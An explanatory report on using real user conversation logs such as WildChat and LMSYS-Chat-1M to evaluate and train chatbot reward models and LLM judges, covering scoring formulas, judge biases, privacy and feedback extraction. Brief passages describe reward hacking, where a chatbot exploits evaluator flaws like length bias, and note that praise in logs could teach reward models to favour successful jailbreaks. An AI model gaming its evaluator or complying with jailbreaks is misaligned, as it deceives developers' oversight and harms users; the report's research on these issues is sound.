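# Real user conversations as evaluation data for chatbot reward models

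## What are reward models, and what does a real conversation add?

A reward model is a trained model that reads a chatbot's reply and the conversation before it, then returns one number meant to represent the reply's quality. Developers use this number to train chatbots to give replies that score well, and to choose the best of several candidate replies. Since about 2023, they have often used a general large language model (LLM) for the same work, with written instructions to score a reply or say which of two is better. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. In this report, "evaluator" means either a reward model or an LLM judge where the difference does not matter.

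Every evaluator depends on judgments about which replies are good. Most of these judgments have come from people paid to compare replies and, increasingly, from other language models. Meanwhile, deployed chatbots have generated a huge number of conversation logs, which store the text of users' exchanges with them. In these exchanges, users sometimes make clear that they didn't get what they wanted.

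### How a score trains a chatbot

After its first stage of training, on internet text, a language model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further to act as a chatbot, gave the name and the dates of the presidency, then stopped.

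The standard recipe for that further training dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 and has three steps. Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it learns to answer questions. They then collect human comparisons of replies and train a reward model on them. Finally, the chatbot writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

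The last step usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The score only approximates quality, and heavy training on an approximation tends to exploit its errors. If a reward model slightly overrates long answers, the chatbot will learn to write long answers. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the evaluator's flaws without improving the reply.

Human preference is no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two newer methods alongside RLHF. For mathematics and code, a program can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers can write a rubric (a list of explicit criteria) and have an LLM judge assess the response on each criterion. Programs still can't check much of what people ordinarily use chatbots for. Software can count the words in a job application, for example,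 but the application's quality is a matter of opinion.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Most reward models learn from preference pairs: two replies to the same context, one labelled better than the other. The context is everything said in the conversation before the reply. To turn such comparisons into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of reply A. Then

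P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the predicted chance that a person would prefer A is about 82%. Equal scores would give 50%. The formula uses only the difference, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 82%, and a score of 2.0 can't be interpreted by itself.

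Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled winner. If the annotator chose A, the loss is about 0.20. If the annotator chose B, the loss is about 1.70, and the training algorithm makes a larger correction. The reward model is usually an ordinary language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the reply into one number.

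The label in a preference pair records only which reply somebody found better. As Lambert points out, the chosen reply need not be correct, since both replies may be wrong, or both right.

Some developers train the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced one such method, DPO, which raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the chatbot as the baseline. DPO still needs the pairs, so their source matters just as much.

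The usual test of an evaluator is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it picks the reply labelled as better; guessing gives 50%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the test harder in *RewardBench 2* by setting one good reply against three bad ones in most subject areas, which lowers the accuracy expected from guessing to 25%. The best reward model in their results averaged 84.1 out of 100. They also found that training with the top-scoring reward model does not guarantee a good chatbot, and that performance can drop significantly if the reward model and the chatbot come from different model families.

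### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs no special training. In the best-known version, the developer gives it a user's question, two replies, and instructions to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, explain its reasoning, and finish with a verdict of A, B or tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. Judges can also give a pointwise score, which rates a single reply on its own.

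These judges have two recurring faults. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes position bias as favouring the earlier reply in a comparison, and length bias as preferring wordy replies regardless of quality. The best-known prompt already includes instructions to ignore both order and length.

That has not solved the problem. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages. On average, only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the replies switched order. The figure ranged from 31.1% for the small Qwen2.5-7B to 87.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. All twelve judges are older than the best models of late 2026.

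Length bias is harder to assess because people also prefer longer replies. In the same tests, the human annotators chose the longer reply in 60.2% of comparisons and the judges chose it in 64.9%. On overall quality, this gap disappeared when the two replies were similar in length and grew to 9.1 percentage points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Longer replies also tend to contain more content, so the figures do not show that wordiness itself caused the gap.

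In *AMULET*, Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues (2025) guarded against position bias by running every comparison twice, once with the replies in each order, and counting the judge as right only if it picked the better reply both times. Reward models that score one reply at a time avoid position bias, but they can still overrate long replies.

### One conversation, three kinds of data

An invented conversation shows what a log can provide. A user asks a chatbot for a 150-word cover letter that does not mention salary. The chatbot writes 300 words, including a sentence about salary. The user replies, "Too long, and I said no salary". The chatbot writes a corrected letter, and the log ends. The log has two turns, each made up of one user message and the chatbot's reply.

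A developer can get at least three different records out of this log:

| Record | Context | Replies | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise label | The request | The 300-word letter | Poor |
| Preference pair | The request | Both letters | Corrected letter is better |
| Test item | The request | Both letters | The same label, hidden from the evaluator |

The pointwise label takes the least work. The user complained, so the first letter gets a low mark. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on such labels, using a scale from 1 for outright rejection to 4 for clear satisfaction. The cover-letter complaint would probably get a 2, their mark for a user who corrects an error. A pointwise label needs only one reply, which matters because most logs hold only one reply to each message.

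A preference pair needs two replies to the same context, but the chatbot wrote the corrected letter after reading the complaint. The developer therefore has to treat the corrected letter as a reply to the original request. That is fair here because the complaint only repeats conditions the user had already set. If the user had written "make it warmer" instead, the corrected letter would satisfy a wish the chatbot could not have known about when it wrote the first letter, and the first letter would be ranked lower for not meeting it. The developer should also cut any opening apology from the corrected letter, or the reward model may learn to treat apologies as a sign of quality.

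The user also never said that the corrected letter was good. They may have sent it, or they may have given up and written their own. We can only infer that it is better than the first letter, but the inference is safe in this case because anyone can count the words and check whether it mentions the salary.

For the test item, the developer hides the complaint, shows the evaluator the request and both letters, and checks whether it rates the corrected letter higher. An evaluator with a length bias could well fail, because one letter is twice as long as the other. The developer can also use the same request for replay, in which a newer chatbot writes a new letter and an evaluator scores it. The original user can't object to the new letter, so the result is only as reliable as the evaluator.

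Real logs contain cases much like this one. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a one-word yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and points out that they asked for only one word. In such cases, the log adds a judgment from the person who needed the answer, made while they still needed it.

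A benchmark can use prompts from real users without recording what those users thought of the replies. About 70% of the prompts in Malik and colleagues' test set came from real chatbot users through WildChat, a project that collects conversations with users' consent. But other models generated most of the replies later, and the researchers decided which were good without input from the people who wrote the prompts, using LLM judges, checking programs, majority votes and manual review. Popular benchmarks for judges also tend to include only one or two user messages per conversation, as Ramnath and colleagues note, so they seldom show a user complaining and the chatbot correcting its reply.

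### Who supplies the label

Labels come from four sources, and they differ in price, in quantity and in who is doing the judging.

Paid annotators work to written guidelines and can take their time. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators earned $25 an hour on average and spent about 12 minutes on each pair, or roughly $5 a pair for preferences and written reasons on five criteria. Lambert puts the 2026 rate at $1 or more for a single piece of preference data, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. Even careful labels are uncertain. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree and that a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong. The annotator is also not the person who needs the reply, such as the job applicant who will use the cover letter.

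Lambert estimates that LLM judges cost less than a cent per label. As a rule of thumb, he considers machine labels more consistent than human labels but more biased. This bias is a problem because judges share it. The five best judges in the *PRIMEAPE* tests agreed with one another more than with people (0.46 versus 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their majority vote did not beat the best single judge.

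Users give explicit feedback when they vote through the interface, for example by clicking a thumbs-up or choosing between two replies. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two replies and asked which they prefer, and visitors to the public site Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, compare replies from anonymous models. The voter is normally the person who asked the question, an advantage no annotator has. Votes can still be close to arbitrary. Lambert, for example, reproduces a choice ChatGPT offered him between two replies that said nearly the same thing.

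Users who only reply give implicit feedback, which is approval or dissatisfaction that a developer infers from what they write or do next. It costs nothing to collect and exists in enormous quantities, but most follow-up messages don't indicate how good the previous reply was. Peng and colleagues had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, whose chatbots were mostly versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

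A user's silence is hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who is satisfied with a reply but does not copy it, so a missing signal cannot count as disapproval. Users are also more likely to react to some replies than to others. For example, a user is likely to complain about an application letter that is twice the requested length, but may not complain about one that overstates the applicant's experience. A reward model trained on complaints would then learn much more about length than about honesty.

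Reward models trained on real conversations may be better evaluators. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of personalised research tools, found that LLM judges were unreliable at predicting whether real users would be satisfied, even when given worked examples. The study suggests training reward models on data from real users instead.

Whether real conversations are better for testing evaluators is a separate question from whether they are better for training them, because wrong labels affect the two differently. Training can still work with a fair number of wrong labels if they are scattered at random, since the errors partly cancel over many thousands of examples. In a test, wrong labels lower the score of even a perfect evaluator. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, an evaluator that judges every pair correctly will score 90%, and its developers cannot tell from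 that score whether the evaluator or the labels were at fault.

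## How do recorded user conversations differ from benchmark dialogues?

Companies that run chatbots hold most of the world's conversation logs and rarely release them. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) attribute this to competition and the proprietary nature of the data in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. Outside researchers therefore rely on a few public collections. Each collection attracted its users in a different way, which affects what they asked for, how they behaved, and how well an evaluator trained on their conversations will work elsewhere.

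### WildChat

To collect the WildChat conversations, researchers put chatbots running on OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and demonstrations, and let anyone use them for free. In return, users let the researchers record and publish their conversations. According to the dataset's paper, *WildChat* (2024), users had to accept a data agreement and then confirm their consent again. They did not need an account.

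The 2024 release has 1,039,785 conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, dating from April 2023 to May 2024. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts 478,498 of them, or 46%, as English. Each conversation comes with the user's country and a hashed (scrambled) IP address, which researchers use to group conversations that probably came from the same person.

A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. Its public version has nearly 3.2 million conversations, fewer than the name suggests, because it excludes the toxic ones. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) reports that most conversations from the final year were with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini. These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

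WildChat's users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared them with people who used Bing Copilot, Microsoft's consumer chatbot, in 2024. They used an LLM to sort conversations from both sources by purpose and by subject, then compared the results using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For purpose, WildChat's divergence was 0.34 from Copilot's least active users and 0.26 from its most active ones. For subject, the figures were 0.28 and 0.19. WildChat as a whole was therefore closest to Copilot's most active users, but not very similar even to them. Creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations among WildChat's least active users and 3.5% among Copilot's, while travel made up 0.6% and 3.2%. Hicke and Tomlinson think the likely reason is that WildChat's chatbot was hosted on Hugging Face, which casual users rarely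 visit.

Some of the recorded users were programs. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in traffic late in the collection period, with many prompts that followed identical templates for jobs such as translation. They dropped everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of this traffic. They also removed 3,099 addresses that looked shared or were exceptionally busy, which alone removed 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the public release. Developers can't infer user satisfaction from automated traffic, because a script's next prompt doesn't reflect an opinion of the last reply.

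Even the human traffic in WildChat depends heavily on a few people. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) found that writing stories was the most common task when they sampled conversations at random, but requests for explanations came first when they took only one conversation per IP address. They also suspect that some people used WildChat to hide their activity from OpenAI, which could otherwise have banned them. This would make erotic stories and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a chatbot to break its safety rules) more common than in ordinary use.

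### LMSYS-Chat-1M

Zheng and colleagues collected one million conversations with 25 chatbots on a free website between April and August 2023. The site hosted Chatbot Arena's anonymous comparisons, but visitors could also choose which two models to compare or talk to just one. The conversations came from 210,479 IP addresses. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) counts 777,453 conversations in English, about 78% of the total.

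Consent was simpler than for WildChat. Visitors had to accept the site's terms of use, which allowed the researchers to release their conversations.

The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are spread very unevenly across models. Vicuna-13B, a small open model that the site offered by default, took part in 490,712 of them and GPT-4 in only 7,304. Most of the replies therefore come from weak models of 2023. Zheng and colleagues argue that the prompts are still valuable because developers can have better models answer them. The dataset also leaves out the visitors' votes, which appear in a separate and much smaller release of 33,000 Arena conversations.

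Zheng and colleagues report that most LMSYS visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, likewise say that LMSYS users came to evaluate chatbots, while WildChat users came with daily tasks. They describe the LMSYS conversations as shorter, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, and found that WildChat's prompts scored higher on a rubric for prompt quality. The difference isn't absolute, since LMSYS-Chat-1M includes ordinary conversations with a single model and some WildChat users test limits. But it affects how feedback should be interpreted, because someone who tests a chatbot with a riddle already knows the answer and loses nothing if the reply is wrong, while someone who asks for a cover letter needs the letter.

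### Shared links and donated conversations

A third way to get logs is to gather conversations that users have already published. ChatGPT and its competitors let people create a public link to a conversation. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations from such links, covering five platforms and 95 languages between April 2023 and October 2025. The platforms are unevenly represented. In a language-filtered version of the dataset, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counts 94,086 conversations from ChatGPT out of 129,584, and only 911 from Claude.

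ShareChat preserves details that WildChat's plain interface never showed, such as the sources a chatbot cited, but its conversations are selected differently. People share conversations that they find impressive, funny or useful, and rarely share ones they gave up on after two messages. Mireshghallah and colleagues found much higher rates of explanation, information retrieval and coding in ShareGPT, an older collection of shared ChatGPT conversations, than in WildChat, and attribute this to users choosing what to share. Consent is also weaker for shared conversations, since someone who makes a link public may only have meant to show it to a few friends.

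*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a browser extension meant to give users more control. It records a volunteer's conversations on several chatbot sites and keeps them on the volunteer's computer for 24 hours, during which the volunteer can delete them or rate them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The extension then uploads the conversations that weren't deleted, and a program on the server removes names, addresses and phone numbers.

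The ShareLM collection combines these donations with existing datasets in one format. In 2024 it had over 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models, but much of that comes from WildChat and the Chatbot Arena data, so adding its size to theirs would count many conversations twice. It also includes HH-RLHF, which Anthropic built from paid workers' conversations, so a developer who wants only spontaneous use has to filter by the source field. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledged that the extension did not yet have many users.

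Public logs of newer kinds of use are still small. SWE-Chat, from 2026, has roughly 6,000 conversations between software developers and coding agents, mainly Claude Code.

### What anonymisation leaves behind

Before releasing WildChat, its makers ran the text through Presidio, a Microsoft tool that uses fixed rules to find personal details. Mireshghallah and colleagues then ran a second detector over a sample of the English conversations, and it flagged personal details in more than 70% of queries. Most were names of people and organisations. The figure overstates the harm, because many of the names belong to characters in stories and the detector sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses. But the researchers also found a genuine passport number and what looked like working access keys for online services.

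Other sensitive material has no fixed format for a detector to look for. GPT-4 labeled almost 15% of 5,000 conversations as touching on subjects such as sexual preferences or drug use. People also pasted in private emails and letters about others. WildChat had consent to publish from its users, but not from colleagues whose emails they pasted.

User messages can reveal personal information even after explicit details are removed. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) covers 1.24 million user messages from ChatGPT histories. An LLM classifier found personal information in 34.5% of them, although only 0.3% stated the user's gender. The researchers could still infer users' gender and country after filtering out every explicit disclosure.

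Pham and colleagues tested whether text alone can link an anonymous conversation to a known user. They converted each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and matched each anonymous conversation to the closest one from a known user. When they limited false matches to 10% of the people outside the known group, the method correctly identified at least one conversation for up to about 10% of the known WildChat users. The share was 50–75% for SWE-Chat, but that result comes from only about 30 developers. Rewriting the prompts to disguise the author's style made almost no difference.

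Users can do little to withdraw their conversations once a collection is public. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept requests to delete published conversations, but warn that someone has very likely already downloaded an old copy.

### Most real conversations are short

Many recorded user conversations are as short as benchmark dialogues, which have one or two questions. The average WildChat conversation has about 2.5 turns. According to *WildChat*, 41% of conversations have more than one turn and 3.7% have more than ten. The 59% that end after a single reply contain no later message that could show how the user reacted. The conversations that continue average about 4.8 turns.

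Conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M average 2.0 turns. Those in HH-RLHF, which paid workers wrote, average 2.3 by Zheng and colleagues' count, so the average number of turns does not separate real logs from curated data. Message length differs more, with user prompts averaging 69.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 18.9 in HH-RLHF. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that opening requests in WildChat average 725 characters, perhaps because many users paste in text or code for the chatbot to work on.

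About 38,000 conversations in the 2024 release (3.7%) are long, far more than any hand-written benchmark offers. But researchers have to select them, and the selected conversations differ from the rest. A conversation can reach its twelfth turn because the task is complicated, the user enjoys role-play, or the chatbot keeps failing. Feedback is also much more common in later turns. Results from long conversations therefore apply to a minority of users, and an evaluator that does badly on them may still handle most conversations well.

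### Who wrote the prompts, and what they asked for

Researchers often compare recorded user conversations with four curated datasets. For HH-RLHF (2022), workers talked to Anthropic's chatbot and chose between two replies during the conversation. MT-Bench (2023) has 80 two-turn questions written by researchers. RewardBench (2024), the predecessor of RewardBench 2, tests reward models on prompts with one good and one bad reply, and takes most of its prompts from earlier test sets. Nvidia released HelpSteer2 (2024) as training data for reward models. Paid annotators rated its replies, but most of its prompts came from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through ShareGPT.

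| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | Turns | Who judged the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Users of a free chatbot | 2.5 on average | Nobody, apart from users' later messages |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors trying out models | 2.0 on average | Nobody, apart from users' later messages |
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers | 2.3 on average | The same workers |
| MT-Bench | Researchers | Always 2 | LLM judges and human raters |
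| RewardBench | Mostly authors of earlier test sets | Usually 1 | The benchmark's makers |
| HelpSteer2 | Mostly ChatGPT users | Usually 1 | Paid annotators |

HelpSteer2 shows that "real" and "curated" are matters of degree, as does RewardBench 2 with its WildChat prompts.

MT-Bench spreads its questions evenly over eight categories, including writing, mathematics, coding and the humanities. Real users' interests are less evenly spread. When Zheng and colleagues sorted prompts from 100,000 LMSYS conversations into 20 groups, five groups concerned coding and software and three concerned unsafe topics. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, describes a cluster of WildChat requests for help writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a cluster about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Two of Zheng and colleagues' groups contained many near-identical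 prompts, which they think scripts may have submitted in batches, so a large cluster doesn't necessarily reflect a need that many people share.

Real users also leave out details that a benchmark question must include so that a judge can mark the answer. Users often discover what they want by seeing a reply. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who receives a plot and then asks the chatbot to label the y-axis. It is unclear whether the first plot was a bad reply, because the user hadn't asked for labels but most people would expect them. Curated tests tend to exclude such cases because they have no clear answer, but deployed chatbots encounter them constantly. Some WildChat users had no task at all and wrote only "Hi".

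Toxic prompts are common in both logs. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 54,427 of the million LMSYS conversations, or about 5%, and Zheng and colleagues expect the true number to be higher because the tool misses a lot. *WildChat* reports that at least one of two detectors flagged just over 10% of user messages. Because the units and detectors differ, these figures don't show that WildChat is twice as toxic. MT-Bench has no toxic prompts. HH-RLHF has many, because Anthropic asked some workers to provoke harmful replies, and RewardBench has a section on safety. In curated data, the designers choose how much toxic content to include and decide in advance that the chatbot should refuse.

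Users in recorded conversations may want a chatbot to comply with inappropriate requests. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections they studied, and the examples they read included users praising chatbots for complying with such requests. A reward model trained on this praise without filtering would learn to favour successful jailbreaks.

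### Measuring diversity

Jin and colleagues tried to put a number on how varied real requests are. They took 500 examples from each of three datasets and converted each context into an embedding. They then computed the cosine distance between every two contexts in a dataset and averaged the results. For two embeddings a and b,

distance(a, b) = 1 − cos(a, b).

The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, so the distance is 0 for texts with the same meaning and about 1 for unrelated ones. With 500 examples, there are 124,750 pairs to average.

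| Dataset | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.865 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.848 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.751 |

The gap to HH-RLHF is large enough to take seriously, and it makes sense, since 143 workers on the same job will produce more similar conversations than strangers with their own tasks. The gap to HelpSteer2 is only 0.017, which is weak evidence of a difference with one sample of 500 from each. HelpSteer2's prompts also came mostly from real users, so the measurement may reflect who wrote the prompts more than whether the data came from a raw log.

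Jin and colleagues drew their WildChat sample from the preference data they had generated for training, after removing Midjourney requests and users with too little history or feedback. The raw WildChat collection could therefore score higher or lower.

A mean distance also hides repetition. If 50 of the 500 WildChat contexts were copies of a single spam template, the copies would form only 1,225 of the 124,750 pairs. The mean would fall from 0.865 to about 0.857, and the dataset would still score as more diverse than HelpSteer2. The measure also doesn't show whether the requests are typical, difficult or worth answering, and a collection of random web pages would probably score very high. The measure does support the modest claim that training only on HH-RLHF leaves out many kinds of request that real users make.

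### What curation gives in return

Benchmark makers can choose questions with known answers, but with logged conversations it is hard to tell afterwards even whether the chatbot did the job. Hicke and Tomlinson had two people read a sample of conversations and judge whether the user's main task was complete. The two agreed on only 62% of the conversations, and their agreement was 0.25 on a scale that corrects for chance. The sample deliberately included many doubtful cases, and estimated agreement on typical conversations is higher. Still, when two careful readers disagree about whether a task was complete, their judgments can't serve as a standard for testing an evaluator.

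Curation also lets a benchmark's makers include enough examples of rare subjects, such as a hundred conversations about travel. A random sample of a thousand WildChat conversations would contain about six, too few for a developer to tell whether an evaluator judges travel advice well.

Many real prompts are also too easy or too vague to separate good models from bad. Zheng and colleagues had an LLM rate Arena prompts from 1 to 10 for how well they would test a model's problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness, then checked how users had voted. GPT-4 beat the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo in 52% of comparisons on 50 top-rated prompts, but in only 22% on 50 bottom-rated ones. The researchers then built a test from the 200 prompts that three models all rated 9 or higher. It separated open models from the best commercial ones more clearly than MT-Bench did, but it was less like ordinary use.

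The last advantage of benchmark dialogues is repeatability. Every MT-Bench run uses the same 80 questions, whereas "WildChat" can mean quite different data in different papers. *Invisible failures* kept only English conversations, excluded those with adversarial or explicit labels, and sampled 100,000 of the rest. Hicke and Tomlinson kept all languages but stopped before September 2024, while Pham and colleagues concentrated on the last year of data. Two findings about "real users" can therefore disagree just because the researchers excluded different conversations. The drawback of fixed public questions is that they leak into training data.

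### Real users on assigned tasks

Some researchers recruit people to hold real conversations on assigned tasks. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a Chinese collection of this kind. The collection's 90 users worked with a chatbot on recipes, gifts, travel plans and learning a new skill. They rated each of the 6,474 replies from 1 to 5 and gave reasons for low ratings.

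The person who received each reply also rated it, which solves the biggest problem with WildChat. The ratings cover even the dull replies that nobody would otherwise bother to praise or complain about. Because everyone worked on the same four kinds of task, researchers can also compare how different people rate replies to similar requests.

Assigning the tasks makes the requests less natural. Participants may not be taking the trip they ask about, so a poor travel plan may not affect them, and being asked to rate every reply probably makes people more critical than they would be in ordinary use. Ninety people planning in Chinese also don't represent programmers or users who want help with a difficult letter. Collections like this one are better for testing whether an evaluator can predict a person's satisfaction than for finding out what people ask chatbots to do.

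## How can a quality label be read from a user's next message?

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain users' messages but no user ratings of the replies, so a developer has to use the user's next message to infer whether a reply was good. The developer must decide whether the message reacts to the reply, whether the reaction is favourable, and whether the reply deserved it. Researchers have used different criteria for these decisions, and their estimates of the share of follow-up messages that contain feedback range from 18% to more than 90%.

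### Five kinds of feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts feedback into five categories adapted from earlier research on how users react to chatbot errors. The examples in the table come from the invented user who asked for a 150-word cover letter that doesn't mention salary. The last column shows how many real cases one of the researchers found in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

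| Category | What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Repeats or rewords the request | "Write a short cover letter, max 150 words, nothing about salary" | 37 |
| Error with correction | Says the reply is wrong and how to fix it | "No, I wanted 150 words" | 18 |
| Error without correction | Says only that the reply is wrong | "That's not right" | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | Asks for something the reply should have included | "Can you add a greeting?" | 24 |
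| Positive feedback | Thanks the chatbot or confirms the reply is good | "Great, thank you!" | 9 |

The researcher read the first 300 conversations with more than one turn and kept 223 after dropping those that were offensive or not in English. Of these, 77 (35%) contained feedback. There were 101 cases of feedback in total, and only nine were positive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues find this unsurprising, because correcting a chatbot may get the user a better answer, while thanking it has no practical benefit.

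Praise is easy to recognise from words like "thanks" and "great". A reader can recognise rephrasing only by looking at the earlier request, since the new message may not mention the reply. Requests for clarification are the hardest to interpret, because the reply may have been mostly right. A developer who treats all four negative categories alike will give the same bad label to a false answer and to a good answer that left out a detail.

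Every category requires some evidence in the text. The earlier research also had a category for users who ignore an error and carry on, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues left it out because it can be applied only if someone has already established that the reply contained an error.

To check the labels, a second person relabelled 68 of the conversations. Researchers usually report agreement of this kind as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

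kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

When two people judged whether messages contained feedback, their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.65. For example, they would get that kappa if they agreed on 85% of messages and would agree on 57% by chance (0.28 / 0.43). When both saw feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time. People can therefore apply the categories fairly consistently, though many messages remain open to argument.

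### Detecting feedback with a language model

A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the five definitions to Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, and asked it to copy out any feedback it found. It flagged 134 passages in the hand-labelled conversations, and 58 of them matched the researcher's labels. Its precision (the share of flagged passages that were correct) was 43%, and its recall (the share of the 101 real cases that it found) was about 57%. It never confused praise with complaints, but it put only 38 of the cases in the right category.

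Some of Mixtral's errors are debatable. One user told a chatbot they were interested in how it worked, got a general explanation, and asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this as a request for clarification, while the researcher considered it a new question. The definitions did help. Without them, when asked only for passages that revealed the user's satisfaction, Mixtral returned 693 passages, none of which matched the hand labels. Many came from users' original requests, written before there was a reply to judge. Mixtral's confidence ratings didn't help, because it gave the top score to over 96% of its answers.

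The method produced 173,859 examples of feedback from all of LMSYS-Chat-1M. If its precision stayed at 43%, more than half of them are not what the researcher would have called feedback.

The researchers argue that such noisy data is still useful. They trained three small models on about 8,400 replies that users had apparently praised, and a human annotator preferred the trained models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the originals were base models, which had not been trained to chat. When the researchers trained the largest model on the same number of random LMSYS replies, it won 75% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 78% for the model trained on praised replies. Choosing replies that users had praised therefore added only a little to the improvement from training on chatbot conversations.

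### WildFeedback: from a complaint to a preference pair

A complaint shows that one reply was unsatisfactory, but a preference pair also needs a better one. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, had a language model write it. They started from the 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one turn and used GPT-4o at each stage:

1. GPT-4o labels each user message with any of nine signs of satisfaction and nine signs of dissatisfaction. Signs of satisfaction include gratitude, praise and following the chatbot's advice. Signs of dissatisfaction include pointing out a factual error, asking for a revision and wanting more detail.
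2. GPT-4o summarises what the user wanted, for example that they prefer concise and direct answers.
3. The researchers take the conversation up to the reply that caused the complaint as the context, and store that reply as the rejected one.
4. GPT-4o writes a new reply to the same context, with the summary of the user's preferences in its instructions. The instructions also tell it that the reply should be safe.
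5. The researchers store the new reply as the chosen one, alongside the context, the summary and the rejected reply.

The result is 20,281 preference pairs. For the cover letter, the summary might read "The user wants no more than 150 words and no mention of salary". The 300-word letter would be the rejected reply, and GPT-4o's new letter would be the chosen one. The corrected letter that the chatbot sent would not appear in the pair.

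The user never saw the chosen reply. Their complaint is evidence that the rejected reply fell short, but the claim that the chosen reply is better depends on how well GPT-4o summarized the complaint and acted on it. The two replies also differ in ways unrelated to the complaint. Many of WildChat's original replies came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4o, so a reward model trained on these pairs could learn to prefer GPT-4o's writing style.

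Shi and colleagues also made versions of the dataset that avoid this difference by having one small model write both replies, first without the summary and then with it. They used Phi 3, Qwen 2 and LLaMA 3, and kept between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs for each after filtering. But in these versions the user saw neither reply, and only the summary reflects their reaction.

The training results suggest that much of the models' improvement came from GPT-4o's writing. User feedback may have added something, but most of the gain didn't depend on it. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares replies and corrects for length, Phi 3 won 24.3% of comparisons before training and 34.9% after training on the GPT-4o version of WildFeedback. For comparison, the researchers took 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose prompts come from existing instruction collections, and had GPT-4o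 write two replies to each and choose the better one. Training on these pairs raised Phi 3 to 32.5% without any user feedback. LLaMA 3's results were similar, while Qwen 2 did slightly better with UltraFeedback (40.6% against 39.4%).

### Judging replies against a checklist

Shi and colleagues used the same summaries to test chatbots. In their checklist-guided evaluation, an LLM judge receives the context, two replies and the user's summarised preferences, then picks the better reply. They included the preferences so that the judge would apply this user's standards instead of its own.

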